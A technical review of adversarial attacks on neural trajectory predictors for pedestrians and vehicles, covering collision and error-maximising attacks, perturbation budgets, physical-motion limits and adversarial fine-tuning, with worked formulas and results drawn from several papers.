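# Adversarial fine-tuning of trajectory predictors: what training on attacked inputs does and does not fix

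## Trajectory predictors, attacks on them, and training on attacked inputs

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of pedestrians or vehicles and forecasts where they will probably be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need these forecasts to plan their own paths among moving people, and engineers also use them to simulate crowds. Most predictors are now neural networks, and small changes to their input can make them fail. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues showed in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?* (2021) that moving one pedestrian's recorded past positions by less than five centimetres can produce a forecast in which two people collide.

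Adversarial fine-tuning, one proposed defence, takes a predictor that already works on ordinary recordings and continues its training on recordings that an attack has altered, so that it learns to predict well on those too. This makes the attacks less effective, but it is much less clear whether the model learns anything about how people avoid one another or only becomes less sensitive to its input.

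### What goes in and what comes out

In the pedestrian task that Saadatnejad and colleagues used for most of their models, the predictor receives nine observed positions for each person in the scene and predicts the next twelve. Successive positions are 0.4 seconds apart, the interval that *AMENet* (2020) gives for TrajNet, an earlier version of the same public benchmark. At that interval, the history spans 3.2 seconds and the forecast reaches 4.8 seconds ahead. Each position is a pair of ground coordinates in metres, so the predictor takes in 18 numbers per person and outputs 24.

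Write $X^i$ for the history of person $i$, $Y^i$ for the future that the recording contains, and $\hat{Y}^i$ for the future that the model predicts. With $n$ people in the scene, the predictor is a function $f$ with

$$(\hat{Y}^1, \dots, \hat{Y}^n) = f(X^1, \dots, X^n).$$

In this benchmark, the model gets no street map, camera image or destination, so it has to predict from motion alone. Vehicle predictors often get more information, and one of the models that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* also took a road map as input. On the nuScenes driving dataset, their predictors used four past positions to predict twelve future ones, all half a second apart.

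The formula takes every person's history as input because people react to each other. A model given only one person's history could not predict that this person will step aside for someone else. "Socially aware" predictors therefore pass information between people, and *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) describes the main ways of doing so. One family places a grid around the person of interest and fills each cell with information about the neighbour in it. The simplest design records only the neighbour's presence. Social pooling uses the network's internal summary of the neighbour's past motion, and Directional Pooling, the design at the centre of the 2021 fine-tuning experiment, uses the neighbour's velocity relative to the person of interest. A small network compresses the grid into a vector, and a recurrent network combines this vector with the person's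 own velocity to predict the next velocity. Once the observed history ends, the model uses its own predicted positions as input.

Another family uses attention, where the model computes a weight for each neighbour and takes a weighted sum of their information. In both families, a change in one person's history can alter the forecast for everybody nearby.

None of these designs contains a rule against collisions. Kothari and colleagues point out that the usual training only reduces the distance between predicted and recorded positions, so the model has to learn collision avoidance from the examples.

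### Measuring error and collisions

Two distances dominate the literature. Over $T$ predicted steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{Y}_t - Y_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{Y}_T - Y_T \rVert,$$

which researchers then average over all test scenes. A forecast that drifts steadily off course and ends 1.2 m from the true final position has an FDE of 1.2 m and, over twelve steps, an ADE of 0.65 m. Good pedestrian models on crowded scenes are in roughly this region.

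The collision rate is the share of scenes in which two predicted paths come too close at some time step. Saadatnejad and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 m. This measure doesn't use the recorded future, so a forecast can be far from what happened and still be free of collisions. Kothari and colleagues also count collisions between a predicted path and the path a neighbour really took, which is a separate measure. A distance threshold has a known flaw. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023) shows a group of friends or companions walking so close together that the metric registers a collision.

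The two kinds of measure can lead to quite different comparisons of the same models. On real scenes with interacting pedestrians, Kothari and colleagues found that a recurrent network with no social component had an ADE of 0.60 m and predicted collisions in 13.6% of cases. Directional Pooling reduced the ADE only to 0.56 m but cut collisions to 5.4%. The Social Force model, a hand-written simulation in which people repel one another, had a higher ADE of 0.89 m but predicted no collisions.

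Many predictors output several possible futures instead of one. The usual score is then the best-of-K error, which is the ADE or FDE of whichever of the K predictions came closest to the recording. A model that spread twenty paths evenly in all directions, regardless of the history, would often score well because one path landed near the truth, so Kothari and colleagues recommend K = 3. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) still report the best of 20 in *TrajRS*.

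### Attacked inputs and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model fail. For a trajectory predictor, the alteration is a perturbation $\delta$, a list of small displacements, one for each observed position. The attacked input is $X + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance any point may move.

An attack can be carried out physically. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a driver who steers a car along a precisely computed path so that a nearby autonomous vehicle forecasts a lane change and brakes, although the car is going straight. On a motorway, this could cause a rear-end collision. An attack can also be used purely as a test, to search for the worst forecast that a small error in the recorded positions could cause.

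The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights of a network to lower its error. PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data to make the forecast worse. Let $J$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, for example the displacement error or the closeness of two predicted paths. Each round computes

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \alpha \, \nabla_{\delta} J(X + \delta_k)\big).$$

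The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} J$ gives the direction in which a small shift of the observed positions raises $J$ fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the step length. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ keeps the shift within the budget. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 m and a step would move the last observed position 0.26 m from its recorded location, the simplest projection shortens that shift to 0.2 m in the same direction. The next round starts from there. Both Saadatnejad and colleagues and Zhang, Hu and colleagues allow up to 100 rounds.

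PGD needs the model's gradients, so the attacker must know the model or have a good copy of it. It also finds only a local maximum of the loss, so a worse perturbation may exist elsewhere within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and the paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence for image classifiers, but it may not carry over to predictors that output paths, especially those that draw random samples, whose gradients can be misleading.

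### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. In the notation for trajectories it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, X + \delta, Y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the predictor's weights. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of scenes, in practice the training set, and each scene has a history $X$ and a recorded future $Y$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The loss $L$ typically measures the distance between the predicted and recorded futures.

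The inner step, the attack, holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that makes the loss largest. The outer step, training, changes the weights to reduce the loss on that perturbed input. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch, it runs PGD on every scene, then updates the weights on the perturbed scenes as if they were normal data.

If the inner maximum is small, the loss is guaranteed to be small for every allowed perturbation. Training doesn't provide this guarantee in practice, because PGD only approximates the maximum and may underestimate it. Some trajectory defences also use different objectives in the inner and outer steps. For example, a collision attack searches for a perturbation that brings two predicted paths together, which may not be the one that maximises $L$. The resulting examples may still be very useful for training, but the guarantee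 no longer follows.

Adversarial training also requires much more computation. If PGD takes 100 rounds, each training example needs up to 100 extra forward and backward passes through the network before the weights are updated once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues said they left adversarial training out of their defences because it is computationally demanding and generalises poorly from one attack goal to another.

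The formula can be used with any starting weights. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the model is trained on attacked inputs before it can predict anything. Fine-tuning starts with weights that already fit clean data (histories that nobody has altered). It usually needs fewer updates, and the model tends to keep much of what it had learned. The inner maximum in the formula refers to the current weights, so the experimenter has to recompute the perturbations as the weights change. If they are computed only once, against the original model, they will still target the original weights after the model has been updated.

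### Why trajectories are not like images

Mądry and colleagues developed their method for image classifiers, and three of the conveniences of that setting are missing here.

A classifier fails when it outputs the wrong label, but a trajectory predictor outputs coordinates, and almost every forecast is off by some centimetres. An attacker therefore has to define failure first. Saadatnejad and colleagues counted collisions as failures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured displacement error, as well as average deviation to the left, right, front and back, because falsely predicting a lane change can cause a different kind of accident from falsely predicting an acceleration.

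Then there is the number of acceptable answers. A pedestrian who approaches a lamp post may pass it on either side, and the recording contains only the side that this pedestrian took. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, start from the observation that the task has no single correct answer. For a model with K outputs, the straightforward attack looks for the perturbation that maximises the error of the best of them:

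$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert \hat{Y}^{(k)}(X + \delta) - Y \rVert^2.$$

Such an attack succeeds only if it spoils all K forecasts at once.

The last difference is probably the most troublesome. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after a little noise is added, so training can go on using the same label, but a trajectory history has no label that is sure to stay correct. If a pedestrian covers half a metre per step and the last observed position is moved 10 cm to the side, the final step points about 11 degrees off the old course. Somebody who kept walking in that direction for 4.8 seconds would end up 1.3 m to the side of the original line, which is about as large as the normal final error of a good model. A predictor that shifts its forecast after this perturbation may be responding correctly to its input, and training with the old future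 as the right answer trains it to ignore the change. The collision criterion avoids part of this problem. People nearly always avoid bumping into each other, so Saadatnejad and colleagues could treat a predicted collision as a failure whatever the input was.

### The research from 2021 to 2026

In August 2021, Saadatnejad and colleagues published the first collision attack on pedestrian predictors and the first test of fine-tuning on the inputs it produced. In January 2022, Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked vehicle predictors, raising the prediction error by about 150%. They defended the models by adding random perturbations to the training data and smoothing the trajectories. Later that year, Cao, Xu and colleagues published a full adversarial-training method for predictors with several outputs. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) combined a more realistic vehicle attack with its own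 adversarial-training scheme. In 2023, Jiao, Liu and colleagues added a semi-supervised method, cited in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025).

Research on defences then turned mostly to guarantees. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) ran a predictor on many noisy copies of the same history and combined the outputs, which gives a provable bound on how far a perturbation can move the forecast. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the guarantees from the best of several predictions to all of them. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defence on vehicles. They believed they were the first to apply such a defence to trajectories, but Bahari and colleagues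 had already done so.

Trajectory predictors remain vulnerable to attack. *STEP* (2025) attacked four predictors, including the transformer model Wayformer, and their accuracy generally fell. Three of the four lost less accuracy when trained on larger, more varied datasets. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), models with similarly low errors on clean data differed in their sensitivity to attack, so a good benchmark score is not evidence of robustness.

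There is little new work from 2025 and 2026 on adversarially training the forecasters themselves. Schumann and colleagues call research on countermeasures "very limited", which overlooks the training methods of 2022 and 2023 but seems a fair description of the years since. The nearest recent work, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), uses DenseTNT, a forecaster from 2021, to generate dangerous manoeuvres by other cars. It then trains the driving policy, which decides what the autonomous car does, rather than the forecaster.

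## How the attack chooses a perturbation

Most attacks used to generate training examples for trajectory predictors have one of two objectives. A collision attack brings two predicted paths together, while an error-maximising attack moves the forecast as far as possible from the recorded future path. Both can use the same gradient search, but they produce different attacked inputs, so fine-tuning on one kind trains the model for a different problem than fine-tuning on the other.

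### Attacks that look for a collision

Saadatnejad and colleagues call their collision attack S-ATTack, short for "socially-attended attack". It perturbs one person's history and leaves everyone else's unchanged, and the experiments repeat this with each person in the scene as the target. Call the perturbed person number 1. After each change to the history, the predictor makes new forecasts for everybody, and the program measures the distance between person 1 and each neighbour $j$ at each future step $t$:

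$$d_{j,t}(\delta) = \lVert \hat{Y}^j_t - \hat{Y}^1_t \rVert.$$

These distances fill a matrix $D(\delta)$ with one row per neighbour and one column per predicted step, so five neighbours and twelve steps give 60 distances. The neighbours' predicted paths also depend on $\delta$, because the model may predict that they will step aside. In a test scene, the attack failed when its calculation left out these reactions.

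Only one of the 60 distances has to become small, and the three versions of the attack differ in how they pick it. The simplest version, "no attention", minimises all of them together:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert D(\delta) \rVert_F = \min_{\delta} \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j,t} d_{j,t}(\delta)^2}.$$

Saadatnejad and colleagues object that this gives everyone the same weight, including people too far away to collide with. Squaring the distances makes the problem worse, because the derivative with respect to one distance is $d_{j,t}/\lVert D \rVert_F$, so a neighbour 10 m away has ten times as much influence on the search direction as a neighbour 1 m away.

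"Hard attention" finds the smallest distance in each round and reduces only that one:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \Big[\min_{j,t} d_{j,t}(\delta) + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert_F\Big].$$

The second term, with $\lambda_r = 0.1$, discourages large perturbations. The target can change from round to round if another pair becomes closer. However, the closest pair isn't always the easiest to bring together. The model may keep two nearby paths apart, while a tiny change in the history moves person 1's path towards someone farther away.

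"Soft attention" therefore learns the target during the search. Each distance gets a weight $w_{j,t}$, and the attack adjusts the weights and the perturbation together:

$$\min_{\delta, W} \; \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} \tanh\big(d_{j,t}(\delta)\big) + \lambda_r \lVert \delta \rVert_F - \lambda_w \lVert W \rVert_F, \qquad w_{j,t} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j,t} w_{j,t} = 1.$$

$\tanh$ flattens as distances grow. Its slope is 0.79 at half a metre and only 0.01 at three metres, so distant neighbours have almost no effect on the search. The last term, with $\lambda_w = 0.5$, favours concentrated weights. Sixty equal weights have a norm of 0.13, while a single weight of 1 has a norm of 1. The weights start out equal, and by the end of the search nearly all the weight is on one neighbour at one time step.

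All three versions stop as soon as person 1 and a neighbour come within 0.2 m of each other in the forecast. The perturbation budget in the main experiments is also 0.2 m, but the two settings are separate.

The stopping rule affects what a model can learn from the examples. The min-max formula requires the worst perturbation within the budget, but S-ATTack returns the first one that succeeds, so in most of its examples the forecast only just contains a collision.

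### How often the collision attack succeeds

The soft-attention version greatly raised the collision rate of all six models that Saadatnejad and colleagues attacked with a 0.2 m budget.

| Model | How it handles neighbours | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, attacked | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | pools their internal states | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
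| Social-GAN | max-pooling, in a generative network | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| Directional Pooling | pools relative velocities | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | graph convolution | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | attention-based pooling | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

Directional Pooling had the lowest collision rate on clean data, but under attack it did no better than the other models tested on the same benchmark. The last two models look more robust, but their results come from other data, so the table can't show whether the difference comes from the models or the data.

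The mean perturbations are well below the budget, partly because the search stops early. In one scene, an average shift of 0.9 cm was enough to make Social-LSTM predict a collision, and 2.9 cm was enough for Directional Pooling.

A comparison on Directional Pooling separates the effect of aiming from the effect of merely disturbing the input.

| Perturbation | Collision rate | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
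| Random noise | 17.6% | 19.9 cm |
| No attention | 44.7% | 17.9 cm |
| Hard attention | 84.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Soft attention | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |

Random noise used nearly the whole perturbation budget and more than doubled the collision rate, which was 7.3% on clean inputs. The soft-attention attack caused five times as many collisions as the noise, with perturbations about a fifth of the size. Most of the improvement over the untargeted attack came from having a single target. Hard attention raised the collision rate by 40 percentage points, and soft attention, which learns the target, raised it by only another 3. Soft attention was meant to reduce the mean perturbation, but it didn't do so compared with hard attention. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because soft attention also succeeded in some scenes where hard attention failed, and these may have needed larger perturbations.

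The attack misses some perturbations that would cause collisions. When the experimenters fed Directional Pooling perturbations computed against Social-LSTM, collisions occurred in 88.4% of scenes, compared with 88.0% for the attack on Directional Pooling itself, so the direct attack must have failed in some scenes where a successful perturbation existed. The same Social-LSTM perturbations had almost no effect on the rule-based Social Force model.

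### Attacks that maximise the error

The vehicle attack of Zhang and colleagues changes one car's history to make the forecast of that car's own path as wrong as possible. The search can maximise the ADE, the FDE or the average error towards the left, right, front or rear of the car. The four directional errors share one formula:

$$D_u = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{Y}_t - Y_t) \cdot u_t.$$

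Here $u_t$ is the unit vector in the chosen direction at step $t$. Forward is the direction from one recorded future position to the next, so "left" turns with the car on a bend. The dot product keeps only the component of the error along $u_t$. If the forecast is 2 m too far left and 1 m too far ahead at some step, that step counts as 2 m for the left objective, −2 m for the right, 1 m for the front, and 2.24 m, the straight-line distance, for the ADE.

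Errors in opposite directions cancel in this formula. A forecast that is 1 m too far left for half the time and 1 m too far right for the other half has an ADE of 1 m but a left error of zero. The left attack therefore favours perturbations that keep the forecast too far left, as if the car were changing lanes.

In one case study, the left objective increased the leftward error for a car driving alongside the autonomous vehicle from 0.18 m to 1.27 m. According to Zhang and colleagues, the planning rules in Baidu's Apollo driving software would make the vehicle brake at 12 m/s² in response to this false lane change. In another case, the rear objective made a car ahead appear to slow down when its speed was almost constant. The right objective hid a real lane change to the left, so the autonomous vehicle would have recognised it 2.5 seconds late.

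The main experiment tested three predictors on three driving datasets and allowed each observed position to move by up to 1 m. On average, the ADE rose by 167% and the FDE by 150%. The directional attacks caused mean errors of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthways. The average deviation exceeded 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, in 62.2% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider a deviation of that size enough to change how an autonomous vehicle drives. The 62.2% figure seems to include the lengthways attacks, for which half a lane is an odd threshold.

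Individual results also varied widely around these averages. On Apolloscape, a set of urban recordings, the ADE of the predictor Trajectron++ rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m. On NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings, the ADE of another predictor, GRIP++, rose only from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, but its forecasts were already poor before the attack. Even with perturbations limited to 0.2 m, the attack increased the ADE on Apolloscape by 86%.

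Later attacks kept these objectives but searched for perturbations differently. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues used a model of vehicle motion to generate realistic paths. Their attack increased prediction error by more than 50% on ordinary measures and by 37% on measures that account for the autonomous vehicle's planning.

*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the directional formula with a search that needs no gradients. The search starts from a perturbation that already pushes the error past a chosen threshold and moves it step by step towards the recorded history, keeping only changes that still succeed. Like S-ATTack, it is designed to find a small perturbation that just succeeds. The attack made a vehicle appear to perform a false manoeuvre in 41–81% of attempts, and the version targeting general accuracy increased errors 1.9 to 4.2 times.

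### Why the objective matters for training

Fine-tuning can correct a model only on the examples it receives, and the attack's objective determines which failures these examples contain.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* compares several attack objectives against Trajectron++ on the same simulator recordings, in which a car turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. On clean data, the ADE was 0.115 m and 1.5% of the predicted futures hit the oncoming vehicle. The ADE attack increased the error to 4.045 m but reduced predicted collisions to 0.7%. The collision attack increased the error to only 1.371 m but raised predicted collisions to 2.0%. A forecast that is wrong by four metres will often miss the other vehicle, so a model fine-tuned on examples from the ADE attack would see few predicted collisions.

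The contrast between the two attacks depended on how much freedom the attacker had. The perturbations above required motion that no real car could perform. Other attacks changed steering and acceleration only within realistic limits and kept the car's later path close to the original. Under these limits, the ADE attack gave an error of 0.250 m and collisions in 2.1% of predicted futures, compared with 0.295 m and 2.0% for the collision attack. The two objectives may find much the same failures when the attacker is tightly limited, but these results cover one model in one kind of scene, and all the collision rates are low.

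Another result suggests that error-maximising examples contain little information about interaction. Zhang and colleagues removed half, and then all, of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes, and the error under attack did not seem to depend on how many remained. The attack mainly exploited how the models extrapolate a car's own motion. Training on such examples could stabilise this extrapolation, but would probably teach the model very little about how drivers react to one another. S-ATTack examples always involve two people, so they are at least relevant to collision avoidance.

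Some training methods treat each attack objective as a separate problem. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) trained models separately against attacks that shift the forecast to the right, shift it forward or maximise its ADE.

Collision attacks also miss some failures. Saadatnejad and colleagues found scenes in which perturbing person 1's history led to a predicted collision between two other people, because one of them swerved to avoid person 1. S-ATTack doesn't count this as a success, so it doesn't search for such cases.

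S-ATTack also looks only for false alarms, in which the model predicts a collision between people who did not collide. Failing to predict a real collision is usually more dangerous. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* introduces an attack that changes the car's actual future as well as its history, so that the car drives into the oncoming vehicle while the forecast shows it passing safely. More than 70% of the altered paths led to a collision. In the version with realistic steering and acceleration, the predictions had an ADE of 0.11–0.12 m relative to the original future, about the same as on clean data. An ADE attack would reject these examples because the error is too small, and S-ATTack would reject them because the forecast contains no collision.

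### Dependence on the last observed positions

Saadatnejad and colleagues found that S-ATTack's perturbations tend to be largest at the last few observed positions. When they added random noise of up to 0.2 m to one observed position at a time, noise at the last position changed the forecast most. They concluded that the models depend too heavily on the last observed positions and that this makes them vulnerable.

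*TrajPAC* (2023) sampled many histories with shifts of up to 3 cm and fitted a linear formula that relates each coordinate to the size of the prediction error. It examined the coefficients for four newer pedestrian models in one scene. Positions close to the present tended to matter most, and the most influential path was often that of the person being predicted. This supports the finding about recent positions, although one scene is very little evidence.

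Whether the dependence is excessive is harder to say. Suppose a predictor simply assumes that a pedestrian will keep the velocity of the last observed step. With nine observed positions, its forecast for step $t$ is

$$\hat{Y}_t = X_9 + t\,(X_9 - X_8).$$

Moving $X_9$ by 4 cm moves the forecast for step 12 by 13 times as much, or 52 cm. Moving $X_8$ by 4 cm shifts the forecast by 48 cm in the opposite direction. Moving any earlier position has no effect, so an attack on this predictor would perturb only the last two positions. Extrapolating from the latest step is still reasonable, since that step is usually the best evidence of where somebody is heading. Showing that the models rely on it too much would require a model that puts less weight on recent positions and predicts at least as well on clean data, and the noise test doesn't examine this.

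In one case, depending on the last positions seems to have helped. Zhang and colleagues tested FQA, a recurrent predictor that relies mainly on the last two positions. It was less accurate than Trajectron++ on clean Apolloscape data, with an ADE of 2.37 m against 1.31 m, but more accurate under attack, at 5.64 m against 7.11 m. Their explanation is that changes to earlier positions had little effect on FQA, while Trajectron++ used the whole history, so the attacker could influence its predictions through more positions.

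Because the attack concentrates on recent positions, fine-tuning could easily reduce the damage by making the predictor rely on them less. For example, the simple predictor above could estimate velocity from all eight observed steps instead of the last one, using $(X_9 - X_1)/8$. A 4 cm shift of $X_9$ would then move the final forecast by 10 cm instead of 52 cm. This predictor would be much harder to push into forecasting a false collision, even though it would use no more information about other people. It would also respond more slowly when a pedestrian really turned.

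## How large the perturbation may be, and which future is then correct

The perturbation budget also affects what a model can learn from attacked inputs. A small budget produces few failures to learn from, while a large one may alter the history so much that it describes a different movement, and the recorded future may then be the wrong training target. Published budgets range from 3 cm to 1 m.

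### Budgets and the reasons for them

Saadatnejad and colleagues let their attack on pedestrian predictors move each position by up to 0.2 m, because state-of-the-art localisation algorithms misplace people by more than that on average. A robot could therefore receive errors of this size without any attacker. This justifies the size of the perturbations but not their pattern, which a localisation algorithm would rarely produce by chance. Random noise within the same limit did far less harm than the attack.

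For fine-tuning, they reduced the budget to 3 cm without explaining why. Under the larger budget, the attack on Directional Pooling had used an average shift of 4.2 cm, so the smaller one rules out many successful perturbations. Even with the 3 cm limit, the attack caused collisions in 37.3% of scenes before fine-tuning.

Perturbation limits for vehicles mostly come from lane width. Zhang and colleagues used lanes about 3.7 m wide and cars about 1.7 m wide, so a car in the middle of its lane has (3.7 − 1.7)/2 = 1 m on each side. They set the limit at 1 m so that the altered car would stay in its lane and keep its original driving behaviour. The same calculation with a 3.5 m lane gives 0.9 m in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025), the source of the left-turn results above. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction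 against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues adopted the 1 m limit and also tested 0.5 m, for which they gave no separate reason. *AdvDO* also uses 1 m but describes it as half the width of a lane, which would be 1.85 m on the roads Zhang and colleagues used.

The 1 m limit also applies along the road, where a shift of that size can make a car appear to brake or accelerate while it stays in its lane. The limit may be too large sideways as well. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) use the same limit but note that a sideways deviation of 0.3 m is enough to enter the next lane on local roads in the United States.

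The same stated budget can also allow different distances. Saadatnejad and colleagues define the budget as a straight-line distance, but their algorithm limits the two coordinates separately, so a point can move 0.28 m diagonally under a 0.2 m budget. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* defines the limit per coordinate, so a 1 m limit allows a diagonal shift of 1.41 m.

Reducing the budget weakens an attack less than proportionally. On the Apolloscape recordings, the attack of Zhang and colleagues raised the ADE by 239% with a 1 m budget and by 86%, about a third as much, with a 0.2 m budget. The share of attacks that pushed the forecast more than half a lane off course fell from 53.6% to 27%.

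### What a budget can do to a simple forecast

The predictor that extends the last observed step shows how much a budget allows. Rearranged, its forecast for $h$ steps ahead is

$$\hat{Y}_h = (1+h)\,X_9 - h\,X_8.$$

If the attack moves $X_9$ by $\delta_9$ and $X_8$ by $\delta_8$, the forecast moves by $(1+h)\,\delta_9 - h\,\delta_8$. Neither shift can be longer than $\varepsilon$, and their effects add up when they point in opposite directions. The largest possible change is therefore

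$$(1+h)\,\varepsilon + h\,\varepsilon = (1+2h)\,\varepsilon.$$

For the twelfth step this is $25\varepsilon$. The average over all twelve steps is $14\varepsilon$.

| Budget | Largest shift at step 12 | Average shift over 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 0.75 m | 0.42 m |
| 0.2 m | 5 m | 2.8 m |
| 0.5 m | 12.5 m | 7 m |
| 1 m | 25 m | 14 m |

All of these shifts are larger than the 0.2 m at which Saadatnejad and colleagues count a collision. A budget of 8 mm would be enough to move the last predicted position by that distance. With 3 cm, the attack could make this predictor forecast a collision with anyone whose own predicted position at step 12 is within 0.95 m of the target's. With 20 cm, the radius grows to 5.2 m, which includes many people in a crowd.

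These large shifts in the forecast don't mean that the predictor is wrong, because anyone who saw a pedestrian suddenly stop or turn would change their forecast too. Suppose a pedestrian covers 0.5 m per step, which at 0.4 seconds per step is 1.25 m/s. Moving the last two positions 3 cm in opposite directions along the path changes the last step to 0.44 m or 0.56 m, which is still ordinary walking. Moving them 20 cm changes it to 0.1 m, which looks almost like stopping, or 0.9 m, which is a jog. If the positions move sideways instead, the pedestrian appears to turn by 7 degrees with 3 cm shifts and 39 degrees with 20 cm shifts.

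The same applies to vehicles. On Apolloscape, where the predictors forecast six steps, a 1 m budget can shift the simple predictor's forecast by an average of 8 m over those steps. The attack by Zhang and colleagues raised the ADE of Trajectron++ by 5.8 m. The comparison is rough, because their attack also had to respect limits on speed and acceleration, but it suggests that ordinary extrapolation could account for much of the error. A large error under a 1 m budget is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something peculiar.

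### Limits on speed, acceleration and steering

A budget limits each position separately, so an altered path can stay within it and still zigzag in a way that no car could. Zhang and colleagues therefore added limits on speed, on acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For each quantity, they calculated the mean and standard deviation over all test trajectories and required the altered path to stay within three standard deviations of the mean. They say this range covers 99.9% of the data, though it would cover 99.7% of a normal distribution.

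To enforce the limits, the program multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps it within all of them. A violation at one position therefore reduces the shifts at all positions.

These limits can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues attacked models trained only on clean data, first with an attack limited only by the 1 m budget and then with Zhang and colleagues' attack, which adds the physical limits. AgentFormer is a transformer that predicts several futures for each vehicle, and its "mini" version is smaller and uses no map. The errors are the best-of-five ADE.

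| Predictor | Clean data | 1 m budget only | With physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 1.86 m | 8.57 m | 3.34 m |
| Mini-AgentFormer | 2.05 m | 11.53 m | 4.61 m |
| Social-GAN | 4.80 m | 20.15 m | 8.08 m |

The attack added 6.71 m of error to AgentFormer's predictions without the limits and 1.48 m with them, a reduction of 78%. Robust errors that two papers report at 1 m may therefore not be comparable if the papers apply different limits.

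In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues argue that dataset statistics are too coarse to keep a path realistic. The highest acceleration in the nuScenes recordings is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². The comparison is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, whose rule discards extreme values. But a direct test supports the objection, because between 9% and 14% of the paths produced by Zhang and colleagues' attack curved more sharply than a real car can.

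The alternative in *AdvDO* is to alter the driving instead of the positions. The attack changes two controls at each moment, the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ of the path, and a simple vehicle model turns them into speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and finally position:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t.$$

The nuScenes positions are half a second apart, which is too sparse to estimate acceleration reliably, so the program first reconstructs a denser path through them. It then runs PGD on the controls and keeps them within limits taken from real vehicles. A penalty that grows once a position has moved by about a metre keeps the new path near the old one. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of the altered paths to five licensed drivers, who on average judged 2.2 of them to break traffic rules.

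An attack can be strong within realistic limits. When Cao and colleagues applied proper vehicle limits to Zhang and colleagues' attack, it raised AgentFormer's ADE only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m. Cao and colleagues' own attack raised it to 3.39 m without breaking any of the limits. Searching among paths that a car can drive probably works better than finding an impossible path and shrinking it until it becomes possible.

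Physical limits matter more when positions are close together in time. If the attack moves neighbouring positions by $\varepsilon$ in alternating directions, it adds an apparent acceleration of up to $4\varepsilon/\Delta t^2$. For pedestrians, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ m and $\Delta t = 0.4$ s, this is 5 m/s², and S-ATTack has no rule against it. For the left-turn recordings that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues used, with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ m and $\Delta t = 0.1$ s, it is 360 m/s². Their ADE attack on positions produced paths with an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times gravity.

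Adding the limits of Zhang and colleagues reduced the average acceleration only to 49 m/s². Schumann and colleagues point out that their recordings include several collisions, whose extreme accelerations make any limit taken from the data too loose. They limited their own attack to changing the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, with a turning radius of at least 5 m. With these limits, the average acceleration fell to 1.7 m/s² and the ADE under attack from 4.05 m to 1.03 m.

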